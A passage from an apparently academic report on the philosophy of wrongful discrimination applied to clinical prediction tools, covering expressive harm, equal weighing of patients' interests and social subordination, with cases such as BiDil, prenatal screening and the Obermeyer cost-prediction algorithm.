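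Later events weakened the medical case for the racial label. When the manufacturer, NitroMed, applied in 2009 for a patent on a once-daily version, it did not mention a racial effect. A later study of more than 76,000 people found that the drug did not significantly reduce deaths or hospital admissions, and that the results did not differ by race. This evidence does not show contempt, and on Hellman's test the approval looks more like a weak inference than a demeaning act, though a reviewer who gave more weight to the history could reasonably disagree.

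### Whether an algorithm can express anything

People could argue about what FDA officials' reasons for approving BiDil implied, but a trained model has no reasons, so it may seem odd to ask whether it demeans anyone. *Wrongful Racial Discrimination Moral Analysis* (2018) describes discrimination as "fundamentally and originally an act of mind", in which someone notices a difference and treats it as important. If that is right, a program cannot discriminate in the morally important sense.

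In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter (2022) writes that discrimination, as the law understands it, involves a belief that one group is morally superior to another, and that nobody can presume this belief when an algorithm sorts people. Algorithms also create groups that no society has ever ranked, such as dog owners or people who move a computer mouse in a similar way. Wachter still wants the law to protect these groups, but for a different reason. Decisions based on criteria people can neither understand nor control, she argues, make it harder for them to steer their own lives.

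The point about attitudes leaves out the people who use the algorithm. A "whites only" sign on a washroom door has no attitudes either, but people express something by putting it up and leaving it there. In the same way, a hospital can express something by buying a tool, choosing its inputs and acting on its scores. Reinhardt's argument supports this reply: since Hellman does not require an intention to demean, it makes no difference that algorithms lack intentions. Developers may also lack an intention to demean, as in what researchers call emergent discrimination, where a model combines harmless-looking data into a pattern of unequal treatment that nobody planned.

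Suppose a hospital's outpatient department uses a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments. When a patient's score is high, staff book a second patient into the same slot so that the doctor is not left idle. If both turn up, the high-scoring patient waits. The developers trained the model on several hundred items from each patient's record, and it came to rely heavily on whether the patient had a psychiatric diagnosis. Its predictions are accurate, and the average extra wait is ten minutes. Nobody intended to make psychiatric patients wait, but the hospital now routinely treats their time as less valuable, and many of them have been treated as unreliable before.

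The patients may never learn why they wait. Hellman's account covers people who do not know how an algorithm has classified them, which Reinhardt counts as an advantage. If the correct interpretation of a rule is the one that well-informed people would reach, even a hidden rule can express something, and the reviewer can ask how such people would interpret it if they knew about it.

Groups without a history of mistreatment are a harder problem. If the model had relied on whether patients used the hospital's website late at night, Hellman's test would probably find nothing demeaning. *When is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), a review of her book in Times Higher Education, objects to this kind of result. It gives the example of a hypothetical admissions officer who rejects applicants whose first names begin with D because research has linked the letter to poor grades. Hellman would consider the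 practice too isolated to demean those applicants, but the review argues that people readily invent new divisions, which can soon become cruel.

Something similar could happen in the outpatient department. If a red flag appeared beside the names of patients who use the website late at night, receptionists might start to treat them as a nuisance, and within a year the flag could take on a meaning it lacked at first. A reviewer should therefore assess the tool again after staff have used it for some time.

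### The dispute over disability screening

Since the early 1990s, philosophers have debated whether a medical service can insult people who never use it. Some disability advocates object to prenatal and embryo testing on these grounds, which philosophers call the expressivist objection. Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, divides it into two claims. The first is that using or providing tests to avoid having disabled children expresses negative judgements about disabled people, such as that their lives are less valuable. The second is that expressing these judgements in itself wrongs disabled people.

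The philosopher Allen Buchanan rejects the first claim. In his view, a decision expresses a judgement only if people must accept the judgement to be motivated to make the decision, or to make it rationally. Parents may choose a test for many other reasons, such as fear of the strain on their marriage. Bonnie Steinbock likewise argues that a couple who want to avoid having a disabled child need not think less of disabled people.

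This is a demanding standard for expression. Søren Holm gives the example of an artist who burns another country's flag to comment on the fading of nationalism. The artist means no insult, but onlookers have good reason to see one, given what flag burning normally means. Magnusson adds that even an innocent-sounding reason may rest on a prejudiced assumption, such as that raising a disabled child brings parents no rewards.

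Magnusson thinks the objection is stronger against health systems than against parents. Parents' motives vary, but a health system usually gives official reasons for funding a test. Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch found that American health systems often encouraged genetic testing on the grounds that it would mean fewer children with expensive medical needs. A health system can hardly give that reason without implying that such children are a burden.

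Buchanan also argues that people can want fewer disabilities in the world while valuing every disabled person equally. Others compare screening with cancer research, which does not insult people with cancer. The comparison suits some conditions better than others, and deafness is a difficult case. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, 1 in 155 babies was born deaf in the late nineteenth century. Many hearing islanders knew sign language, and locals generally saw deafness as a harmless difference. Much of the disadvantage of being deaf elsewhere came from how hearing people lived. Cancer treatment also helps a person who already exists, whereas selecting against a disability changes who is born.

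The second claim, that the message itself wrongs people, has had less attention. Timothy Murphy denies it, because disabled people can still study, travel and form relationships when other parents use screening. Magnusson answers that relational equality requires a state to treat all its citizens with equal concern and respect, and to be seen to do so. He draws on Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, who argue that laws segregating public washrooms expressed the view that racial minorities were a kind of pollutant. On this view, the message would be the same even if all the washrooms were equally good and the legislators were only trying to please white voters.

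Magnusson then imagines a government that starts funding a test for achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism. Many of the disadvantages of dwarfism come from stigma and poor accommodation, and many people with the condition take pride in their community. The government therefore cannot plausibly claim to be protecting their welfare, and Magnusson concludes that people with the condition could reasonably interpret the programme as a judgement that they have lower status. He reaches a different conclusion about Tay-Sachs disease, which can cause great suffering and early death in children, because the parents' interest in avoiding the disease may outweigh a complaint of this kind.

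His argument about dwarfism assumes that the government has no other respectable reason for the programme. The government could reply that it funds a wide range of tests because parents should make their own decisions, and that this implies nothing about people with dwarfism. The reply would be more convincing if the government's leaflets described family life with a child who has dwarfism, and less so if they mentioned only medical complications and costs. Asch mainly wanted clinics to change how they talked about testing and to give parents fuller information. A hospital that uses a prediction tool may also be able to change what it expresses without giving up the tool.

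### Working out what a tool expresses

A reviewer of the appointment tool could start with the history of the category. For much of the twentieth century, a psychiatric diagnosis could cost people their jobs, their freedom and their credibility, so any rule that disadvantages people with one deserves suspicion. But this history does not make every use of the category demeaning. Most people would find it considerate if the hospital used the same diagnosis to offer patients longer appointments. The BiDil case also shows that one category can have several relevant histories, and a reviewer who knows only one of them may reach the wrong conclusion.

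The reasons the hospital gave are also evidence. Minutes might show that managers expected psychiatric patients to miss appointments because they had trouble travelling or remembering dates. The obvious response would then be a reminder call or help with transport, so the decision to double-book them instead needs explaining. Written reasons can mislead, since staff may have written them after the decision. A sincere reason can also be the source of the problem, as when health systems promoted genetic testing to save money.

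The reviewer should then explain to patients how the tool works and ask whether it demeans them. They know from experience what similar treatment has meant, and may notice things that the reviewer would miss. The reviewer should not consult one organisation and report its opinion as the view of the whole group. Someone who asked only the supporters or only the critics of BiDil could have made this mistake.

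Hellman holds that patients' feelings do not settle whether a practice demeans them. In the screening debate, Jamie Lindemann Nelson questioned whether outsiders should judge if disabled people are right to feel hurt, since pain is an experience and not an interpretation. Both points can be true, because a patient's hurt is real whatever the hospital meant, and the reviewer still has to work out whether the practice demeans patients or someone has explained it badly.

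Finally, the reviewer can imagine the same practice with a more neutral variable. If the hospital double-booked people who lived more than twenty miles away, patients might be annoyed, but few would feel insulted. That suggests the meaning comes from the psychiatric category. If double-booking seemed insulting whatever the variable, the problem would be the double-booking itself. Reinhardt makes a similar point about the prison shorts, which she thinks would have demeaned Black prisoners even if white prisoners had worn them too.

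The comparison also tests the hospital's reasons for using the diagnosis. Suppose the model predicts almost as well from the number of appointments each patient has already missed. The hospital then has little reason to use the diagnosis for the sake of accuracy. However, a variable that seems neutral may not be. If poorer patients tend to live furthest from the hospital, double-booking by distance would make them wait instead.

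The reviewer's judgement can also go wrong. Kershnar notes that Hellman says little about the ideal conditions for interpreting an act, and without them a reviewer can easily mistake a first impression for the correct interpretation. A reviewer who has never had a stigmatising diagnosis may miss the insult in a scheduling rule, and one who expects insults may see them where there are none. It helps if several people with different backgrounds write down their interpretations before discussing them. In this example, the bad history, the weak rationale and the available substitute make a good case that the hospital is demeaning its psychiatric patients, even though the tool is accurate and the wait is short.

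### Whether the message matters in itself

Eidelson doubts that a demeaning message is wrong in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with a tourist who says a word without knowing that it is a local slur. If the word harms nobody and the tourist could not have known better, it is not clear that the tourist has done anything wrong. If the word does cause harm, the harm explains the wrong. If the tourist should have known better, the tourist's failure to consider other people explains it. Breaking a convention seems to add nothing to these explanations.

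Kershnar objects that an act can demean someone without violating any claim that person has. He imagines a custom in which Black men tip their hats to white men, who do not return the gesture. He finds it hard to see whom this custom would wrong if everyone took part willingly and nobody disapproved. He accepts that in reality many people would probably not be willing. But many readers will feel that universal acceptance would make the custom worse, because it would show how completely people had come to accept the racial ranking.

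Expressivists can reply to Eidelson that conventions need no moral weight of their own. They can ask instead what attitude we can reasonably attribute to someone, given everything about the situation. We can attribute ignorance to the tourist, but a hospital that has served the same city for fifty years cannot claim ignorance so easily. If it ignores the obvious meaning of a practice, we can reasonably attribute indifference to it. The reply works well for hospitals, but it brings Hellman's account closer to Eidelson's own view that the wrong lies in how people deliberate.

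The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni has another reply, which gives the message a larger role. He argues that some harms exist only because of what an act conventionally means. People have an interest in social recognition, which includes having others acknowledge their identity as valuable. An employer who fires a woman because she is a woman uses the stigma attached to her sex against her, and so makes it harder for her to value that part of herself. Sangiovanni calls this an expressive harm. If the employer had fired her because of the number of syllables in her surname, she would have lost the same salary without suffering this harm.

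The same could happen to a patient with bipolar disorder who learns that the hospital double-books her because of her diagnosis. She loses ten minutes, as she might if the doctor were dealing with an emergency. But she has reason to think that the hospital sees her illness as the most important thing about her, and she may be reluctant to mention it at her next appointment. Magnusson also thinks that messages of inferior status can damage people's self-respect. He cites John Rawls, who argued that without self-respect nothing may seem worth doing.

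Sangiovanni's reply is less convincing when the victim never finds out. The encyclopedia's example is an employer who hides his sexism so well that the woman he fires is never upset by it. Sangiovanni holds that the employer has still changed the relation between them, but a harm theorist will doubt that she has suffered any additional harm. The question is less pressing for a hospital, because staff see the scores and patients may ask how the hospital uses their records. A hospital that would be embarrassed to explain a rule to the patients it affects has a reason to reconsider it.

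### Who can demean whom

Several critics deny that a person must have power over others to demean them. The encyclopedia recounts the philosopher Sophia Moreau's example of a male student who keeps a female classmate out of a study group because of her sex. Neither student has authority over the other, but he still seems to demean her. At the event for Hellman's book, the legal scholar Anita Allen objected that less powerful people can demean more powerful ones, as David could demean Goliath. Reinhardt thinks no power relation is needed, because anyone can fail to express the respect another person is due.

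In *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau argues that Hellman focuses too much on people's positions in an institution and too little on their social groups. If a white employee spits at a Black boss in front of white colleagues, the boss keeps the job but loses social standing, because the act draws on a history of white people's power over Black people. Hellman allows that unequal status among classmates, or unusual circumstances at work, could change her verdicts. Moreau replies that group inequalities are present in most social situations, so the analysis should include them from the start.

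In most reviews of clinical tools, the disagreement makes no difference. A hospital decides when to see its patients and what to offer them, and many cannot go elsewhere, so it has power over them by any definition. The disagreement matters more when patients have high status outside the hospital. Suppose a model flags lawyers as likely to complain, and staff become guarded with them. The hospital has power over them as patients, but the flag is unlikely to lower the standing of lawyers in society. Moreau's version better explains why this seems a minor insult.

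The disagreement also matters when patients mistreat staff. Suppose software that assigns nurses to patients learns from past refusals and stops sending Black nurses to patients who have refused them. The patients depend on the nurses and have no authority over them, but the refusals can still demean the nurses. By letting the software act on the refusals, the hospital uses its own power to support the patients' prejudice.

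Moreau also objects that messages are only one of the ways discrimination subordinates people. She discusses restaurants that require waitresses to wear high heels and tight clothes while male staff dress comfortably. The rule sends a message about women, but it also makes it harder for them to move and denies them a choice their male colleagues have. These effects would reduce women's power at work even if the rule sent no message.

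The same dress code can also exclude pregnant women and members of some religions, whom the restaurant may simply have overlooked. Hellman treats this sort of indirect discrimination as a separate wrong, that of compounding earlier injustice. Many disparities in clinical tools are more like this than like the prison shorts. Developers who train a skin-cancer tool on very few photographs of dark skin need not be expressing that dark-skinned patients are worth less, and may never have thought about them.

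## Asking whether patients' interests were given equal weight

Developers can wrong patients by ignoring their interests, even if their tool expresses nothing demeaning. Some philosophers think that discrimination is wrong because of this kind of flaw in the decision-maker's reasoning. A reviewer who agrees with them will want to know whose interests the developers considered and how much weight they gave those interests.

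### False beliefs about moral worth

The legal scholar Larry Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, argued that most wrongful discrimination is wrong because of its consequences. He made an exception for treating people worse because one judges them to have less moral worth, which he thought was wrong whatever the effects. His example is the Nazis, whose bias against Jews he considered wrong apart from the suffering it caused.

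If the act is wrong because the belief is false, some odd results follow. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that overestimating someone's worth is as mistaken as underestimating it, so favouring people out of exaggerated reverence would be wrong in the same way as mistreating them out of contempt. An oppressed woman who favours men because she has come to believe they are worthier would do the same wrong as a man who favours men for that reason.

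Lippert-Rasmussen also compares two people who treat someone equally badly, only one of whom believes, through no fault of his own, that the victim is thoroughly undeserving. If the belief makes any difference, the one without it seems to act worse, because he does not even think the victim deserves the bad treatment.

Alexander could reply that the Nazis' beliefs were irrational as well as false, since they had every reason to know better. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that irrationality is a moral fault by itself. Irrationality that comes from hatred may be a fault, but it may then count against the person and not the act. He imagines a sexist professor who denies a colleague a sabbatical because she is a woman. Unknown to the professor, she has a long record of misconduct and should not get one. We could say that he did the right thing but has a bad character.

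The best-known version of his objection, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns animal experiments. Suppose animals and humans have equal moral status. One experimenter believes animals matter less than humans and performs painful experiments on them. Another correctly believes they matter equally and performs the same experiments. The first hardly seems more disrespectful than the second, although only the first holds a false belief.

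Two developers of a clinical prediction tool might both leave patients over eighty out of their test data to save a week's work. One thinks old people's lives matter less, and the other would be shocked by that opinion. The patients are no safer with the second developer, but a reviewer who asked only about beliefs would fault only the first.

### Counting and weighing interests

Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it manifests disrespect for the personhood of the people it disfavours. On his account, this disrespect consists in how people deliberate, so they can show it without believing that anyone is inferior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that respecting people as equals requires trying to find out what their interests are, treating those interests as reasons for or against what we do, presuming that they weigh as much as other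 people's, and not discounting them by favouring others without justification.

Both experimenters fail this test because neither gives an animal's pain the same weight as a human's. Both developers also fail it, because each treated saving a week of work as more important than finding out whether the tool was safe for patients over eighty.

Giving patients' interests equal weight need not produce equal results. Suppose a hospital has £20,000 to improve a tool that checks moles for cancer. It could buy 4,000 more photographs from group A, which would probably find three more cancers a year, or 1,000 from group B, which cost more to collect but would probably find eight. A hospital that counts every patient's cancer equally will pay for group B's photographs. If the estimates were the other way round, it could pay for group A's and leave the disparity between the groups in place without giving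 group B's interests less weight. A prioritarian might still object if group B were worse off.

To apply the test, a reviewer can ask whether the hospital would have accepted this many missed cancers in group A if the groups' positions had been reversed, with the same numbers of patients and the same costs. If not, it has probably given group B's interests less weight. Nobody can observe the answer directly, but the hospital's past decisions may supply evidence. For example, it may once have delayed another tool for six months over a smaller problem that affected most of its patients.

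Some people feel that the experimenter who believes in animal equality is the worse of the two, because he acts against what he knows. Eidelson can agree, since he thinks disrespect comes in degrees. This experimenter shows contempt by defying a status he recognises, whereas the other may have formed his false belief in good faith. Lippert-Rasmussen and Thomsen have also raised the counterexample against Eidelson's version. It is at least hard to say which attitude is worse, but a reviewer of a clinical tool can usually leave that open, because the two experimenters neglect the same interests.

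### Whether reasons can make an act wrong

A man who rescues a drowning swimmer only because he hopes for a reward does the right thing for a poor reason. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that people's reasons generally affect how much praise or blame they deserve, not whether they acted permissibly. If this is true of discrimination, a company could permissibly release a tool while caring nothing about some of the patients it is used on, as long as the facts justified the release.

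By 2015 Alexander had accepted this argument and concluded that it defeats the disrespect view altogether. If an employer's sexist dismissal harmed nobody, he would condemn the employer's character but not the dismissal.

Scanlon himself treats discrimination as an exception. Employers have wide discretion to dismiss staff, but an otherwise permissible dismissal seems to become wrong if the employer's reason is that the employee is a woman. When the dismissal leaves her no worse off, its effects cannot explain why it is wrong, so the employer's reason seems to make it wrong.

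Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak (2025), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offer a rationale for an exception for discrimination. They agree that bad attitudes do not generally make permissible acts wrong. But when people act on such attitudes by discriminating against a marginalised group, their acts partly constitute the group's lower standing. A sexist dismissal therefore differs from a greedy rescue, because greedy rescues are not part of any group's lower standing.

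This rationale covers fewer cases than Eidelson's test. If developers discounted the interests of rich men out of spite, Cullity and Wodak's argument would not show that the developers had wronged them, because rich men are not marginalised. Some readers will welcome that result, but others will think that a rich man with a missed melanoma has the same complaint as anyone else the developers ignored.

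In medicine, a reviewer can often avoid the dispute about motives, because neglect affects what people do as well as what they think. Suppose two hospitals install the same tool for assessing moles, and only one first checks that it works on dark skin. The tool happens to work well for everyone. We can still criticise the second hospital without knowing its managers' motives, because it took an easily avoidable risk with some of its patients.

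Moreau similarly explains the wrong of indirect discrimination as negligence. People who adopt a rule without any wish to disadvantage a group can still fail to treat its members' interests as equal in importance to their own or other people's. Her account seems closer to most clinical cases than Alexander's original one, because few developers think any patient has less moral worth, but many work to tight deadlines.

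Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, propose that wrongful discrimination is wrong in a characteristic way because it is biased, and that bias is a more general kind of mistake than a moral wrong. Their proposal fits cases in which developers never meant to slight anyone, but a reviewer would still have to say who made the mistake and what they should have done instead.

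### Whose reasoning counts when many people make a tool

Each experimenter acts alone, but dozens of people, most of whom never meet, may shape a clinical tool. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Discrimination and Disrespect* (Sahlgren, 2020) applies Eidelson's theory to algorithms and traces some of the problems to separate choices in design, development and use. The table lists five such choices for a tool that a hospital buys from a supplier.

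| Decision | Whose reasoning counts | Documents to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the tool predicts | The supplier's product managers and data scientists | Design notes listing the targets they considered and their reasons for rejecting the others |
| Gathering training data | The supplier's data team and the managers who set its budget | Patient numbers by group and source, and any requests for more data |
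| Testing the tool by group | The supplier's testers and whoever approved the release | The test plan, the results for each group and the approval |
| Buying the tool | The hospital's purchasing and clinical safety committees | Questions to the supplier, its answers and any local test |
| Continuing to use it after a warning | The managers who can change the tool or switch it off | Complaints, incident reports, replies and minutes, all with dates |

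The developers of the mole tool might choose to predict whether a dermatologist would order a biopsy, because clinics record every biopsy order. If dermatologists more often overlook melanoma on dark skin, the tool will learn to overlook it too. The developers' notes may show that they discussed this problem and either chose to predict laboratory results instead or decided that it would affect too few customers to matter. The second decision would be strong evidence that they discounted the interests of patients with dark skin. If the notes mention no alternative, the reviewer can ask how obvious the problem was at the time.

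A shortage of data is weaker evidence, since a company can work hard and still find few photographs. It helps to know what the data team asked for. If a manager refused £5,000 for photographs from a second clinic and approved £50,000 for a new logo in the same month, that suggests the logo mattered more to the manager than the photographs did.

Testing by group takes little extra work once the data exist, so failing to do it is harder to excuse. Developers cannot test every possible group, but they can test those where they have some reason to expect a difference. Anyone who works on photographs of skin, for example, has a reason to check whether a tool's accuracy varies with skin colour. A company that never ran the test will have no document showing that it knew of a problem, and under a theory concerned only with beliefs, this would protect it. On Eidelson's account, the company's failure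 to find out is part of the wrong.

The hospital has a separate duty because it knows its own patients. A tool might work well for the supplier's test population and badly in a city where a third of patients have dark skin. A purchasing committee that asked about price and data security but not about how well the tool works for patients with dark skin has left out something that mattered to a third of its patients.

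Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone has a plausible reason to think somebody else checked. The data scientists assume the testers looked at skin colour, the testers follow a plan that does not mention it, the hospital trusts the supplier's certificate, and the dermatologists trust the hospital. Perhaps none of them has shown disrespect, but nobody has considered the patients' interest in an accurate answer.

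Managers decide who has the job of checking, so the view that such patients suffer a harm but no wrong of this kind excuses organisations too easily. If a hospital makes a named person responsible for the tool's data security and nobody responsible for how well it works across groups, its managers have made a choice that a reviewer can assess. The junior analyst who followed the test plan may deserve no blame.

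Sahlgren doubts that faults in design and use can explain every case. Machine-learning systems sort people by statistical patterns, so they can disadvantage a group even when every developer has taken care. Sahlgren explains what is wrong in these cases by the harm, demeaning meaning and stigma that the results may produce. A reviewer who finds careful deliberation at all five points should therefore still examine the tool's effects.

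### The algorithm that predicted cost

The care algorithm described at the start of this report is a good test of these ideas because researchers could study its inputs, scores and results together. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers were applying tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

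The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital used this prediction to select patients for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

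At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Yet the algorithm accurately predicted costs, as it was designed to do. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

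Both findings are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' biases.

The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the system identified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

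A real tool would achieve less, because it has to predict illness. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, against 16.5 per cent for the total-cost algorithm's group.

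Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. The researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance.

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own records of 3,695,943 insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the article appeared in October 2019, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better version that they hoped to include in a future release.

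### Convenience or disregard

A good deal of evidence suggests that the company made an honest mistake. Sicker patients cost more on average, and reducing costs was one of the programme's aims. The rest of the industry also predicted cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have looked worse in that comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves write that bias of this kind "can arise from reasonable choices".

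Other facts point towards neglect. The article notes that researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew this and thought briefly about the target could have predicted the problem. The company could also have checked, since it repeated the analysis on its own data once somebody asked. The programme was supposed to help patients with complex health needs, so comparing patients' scores with their illnesses was an obvious test of whether the tool worked, even for a company with no interest in race.

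Even if the company never compared scores with illness for anyone, that would not show that it gave all patients' interests equal weight. The neglect was riskier for Black patients, and the evidence of that risk was public. Equal weight requires more attention where there is more reason to expect problems, just as a pharmacist who checks no prescriptions for allergies takes the greatest risk with the patients who have them.

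The company's internal records could support either conclusion. If notes showed that staff had considered a target based on illness but rejected it because many hospitals recorded diagnoses unreliably, that would suggest an honest mistake. The case that the company discounted Black patients' interests would be stronger if it had checked its scores by age and type of insurance but never by race, or if a customer had asked about race and got no answer. An email saying that Black patients were not the customers who mattered would settle the question, but reviewers are unlikely to find one, and its absence would not show that the company gave those patients' interests equal weight.

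Negligence seems the best description of the original choice, given the public evidence. Nothing suggests contempt, and the company's response to the researchers counts in its favour. Readers who give more weight to the industry's common practice may think even negligence is too harsh. But that practice is a weak excuse for the largest firms, because they helped to set the standard and nobody had checked it for racial bias.

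The hospital's managers could also have noticed the pattern before relying on the ranking, because the hospital held both the scores and the medical records that the researchers compared. Individual doctors saw only their own patients and could hardly have detected a pattern that took data from almost 50,000 people to establish.

After October 2019, ignorance was a weaker excuse for everyone. A hospital that continued to rank patients by cost after that had good reason to ask its supplier which target the tool used and to compare scores with illness in its own records. If it had to keep the old version for some months while it tested a replacement, its minutes should show what it did for patients in the meantime, such as asking doctors to review everyone with four or more chronic conditions, whatever their score.

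## Asking whether a tool helps keep a group in a lower position

A hospital that demeans nobody and checks its tools carefully can still run a service that suits some patients much better than others. The cause may be an old equipment standard or a reference chart that none of its current staff chose. Moreau offers a way to judge such cases in *Discrimination and Subordination*. She argues that discrimination can wrong people by helping to keep their social group below others, and that rules and objects can do this without sending any message about the group. She developed the theory further in *Faces of Inequality* (2020).

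### What social subordination involves

Moreau uses "social subordination" to mean a situation in which one social group has a lower standing in society than another. Members of a social group share a socially salient trait, and other people use it to draw conclusions about their character or the roles they can fill. Wearers of crimson velvet were a social group in this sense in Tudor England, because the law reserved the cloth for high-ranking noblemen.

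Some differences in rank are harmless. A surgeon may give orders to a theatre nurse during an operation, and Moreau accepts that managers can have a higher status than their staff at work. She objects when one group ranks lower in many parts of life for a long time, and she describes four features that such situations usually share.

One feature of a lower position, on Moreau's account, is that the group has less power and less of what she calls de facto authority. Somebody with enough guards has the power to move you to another room by force. Authority is the ability to get people to do something willingly, and it depends on their being ready to listen to you and believe you. Moreau gives the example of actresses whose complaints of sexual harassment few people believed before the successful cases against the film producer Harvey Weinstein and others. A patient lacks the same authority if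 she reports that she cannot breathe and staff write down "anxious".

Members of the group also receive less consideration, a term Moreau takes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. People defer to those with favoured traits and give their interests priority, even when everyone's interests should count equally. A trait can also attract censure. For example, some Americans treat being Muslim as a sign that a person may be dangerous.

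Stereotypes make these differences look reasonable. A stereotype can hold people back even when it is statistically true. If most nurses in a country are women because schools steered girls towards nursing, people may think the pattern is natural and keep steering girls into it.

Moreau thinks philosophers have neglected the remaining feature, structural accommodations. These are policies, practices or physical structures that tacitly meet the needs of a more powerful group and overlook those of others. A shop with a step at the door, for example, accommodates people who can walk. People ordinarily use "accommodation" to mean something extra for a minority, such as a ramp for a wheelchair user. But the wheelchair user seems to be asking for special treatment only because nobody notices that the entrance already suits the other customers.

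These features support one another. Moreau describes university departments that hold their meetings from four to six. Colleagues may see a woman who leaves at ten to six to collect a child from day care as a mother neglecting her work, while they would see a man who left at the same time as a scholar leaving early. The timetable suits people who have no children or whose partners look after their children, and the stereotype leads colleagues to hold it against the woman when she copes with the timetable by leaving early.

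A structural accommodation does not necessarily subordinate the people it inconveniences. Most shops close at night, which inconveniences people who work then. Moreau says that if the night workers were all judges and emergency doctors, the opening hours would not lower their standing. In our own society, many night workers are cleaners and security guards, often immigrants whom people already mistrust, so the same opening hours look more troubling. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a tool alone whether it subordinates anyone. Moreau does not offer the four features as a strict definition of subordination, although she expects to find all of them wherever it has lasted.

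### Why a neutral rule can wrong people

This account lets Moreau explain direct and indirect discrimination in the same way. The segregated drinking fountains of the American South openly lowered Black people's standing. A promotion exam for firefighters can also lower their standing without mentioning race, if its questions draw on situations that white candidates are more likely to have faced. The results keep white officers in charge, and people who already think Black firefighters are less competent see no reason to question the exam.

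Moreau (2024), in *Equality, Subordination, and Methodology in Discrimination Theory*, gives the example of the Stetson hat that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police long required its officers to wear. The rule kept out Sikhs who wore turbans. She thinks the people who made it had no attitude towards Sikhs. They wanted a traditional uniform, and it never occurred to them that a Sikh might join. The rule still shut Sikhs out of a national institution, and so helped keep their community in a lower position.

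Overlooking people can mark them as inferior. In one scheme on Toronto's public transport, artists sketched passengers and the transport authority displayed the portraits. Most passengers belonged to visible minorities and many were women, but the portraits showed mainly white men. When Moreau called the director, he told her that "the artists are just drawing what they see". She thinks he was right, and that this was the problem, because the artists evidently saw white men as the normal passengers. Developers who train a tool on whatever photographs a hospital holds could similarly say that they are just using the data available.

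Moreau holds that more than the message matters in such cases, as with the waitresses' dress code. A step at a shop door also keeps a wheelchair user out and makes him present himself as abnormal to get in.

### Deliberative freedom and basic goods

In Moreau's theory, discrimination can also fail to treat people as equals by denying them deliberative freedom or a basic good. Cook, in *The Importance of a Pluralist Account of Discrimination*, uses both ideas to examine a death in childbirth.

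Deliberative freedom is the power to make decisions without being burdened by other people's assumptions about you. Before going to hospital with chest pain, a man with a record of drug use may have to consider whether staff will think he has come for opioids, a worry other patients don't have. Moreau counts burdens like this as discrimination when they amount to treating someone as incapable of running their own life, but now has doubts about that explanation.

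A good is basic for a particular person if she needs it both to be a full and equal participant in her society and to be seen as one, by others and by herself. Which goods are basic therefore depends on where someone lives. A car may be a luxury in a village with a shop and a surgery, but a basic good for someone who lives thirty miles from the nearest doctor.

Cook's case concerns Alyne, a poor Afro-Brazilian woman who died of a haemorrhage. The health system denied her an ambulance, and she could not pay for other transport. When a hospital finally admitted her, it had no emergency care available. Staff had not considered the symptoms she described serious enough for urgent blood and urine tests. In 2011 the United Nations committee that monitors the convention on discrimination against women held Brazil responsible for discriminating against her because of her sex, race and poverty.

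The committee concentrated on the care Alyne did not get. Cook thinks the committee could have explained the wrong better by using Moreau's four features. Alyne had little power in the health system, and staff gave her less consideration than other patients. They also stereotyped her as unable to make medical decisions for herself. High maternal mortality suggested that the system as a whole served white men and failed pregnant women.

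Cook also treats maternity care as a basic good, partly because women die without it. A woman who cannot count on help in labour also cannot plan a family or a working life on the same terms as other people, and she has reason to doubt that her country regards her as a full member. Death is by far the gravest loss in Alyne's case, so a harm theorist may see no need to discuss the others.

The idea is more useful in cases where nobody has died. If a health authority closes a rural maternity unit and uses a risk score to decide which women get a bed in the city before their due date, the score controls access to a basic good. A reviewer might tolerate a gap between groups in a tool for booking eye tests, but the same gap would be much harder to accept in this score.

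### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives a different explanation of what is wrong with much indirect discrimination. Her principle is that if an action will compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason not to do it. People compound an injustice when they treat it, or its direct effects, as a reason for acting and so make the harm worse.

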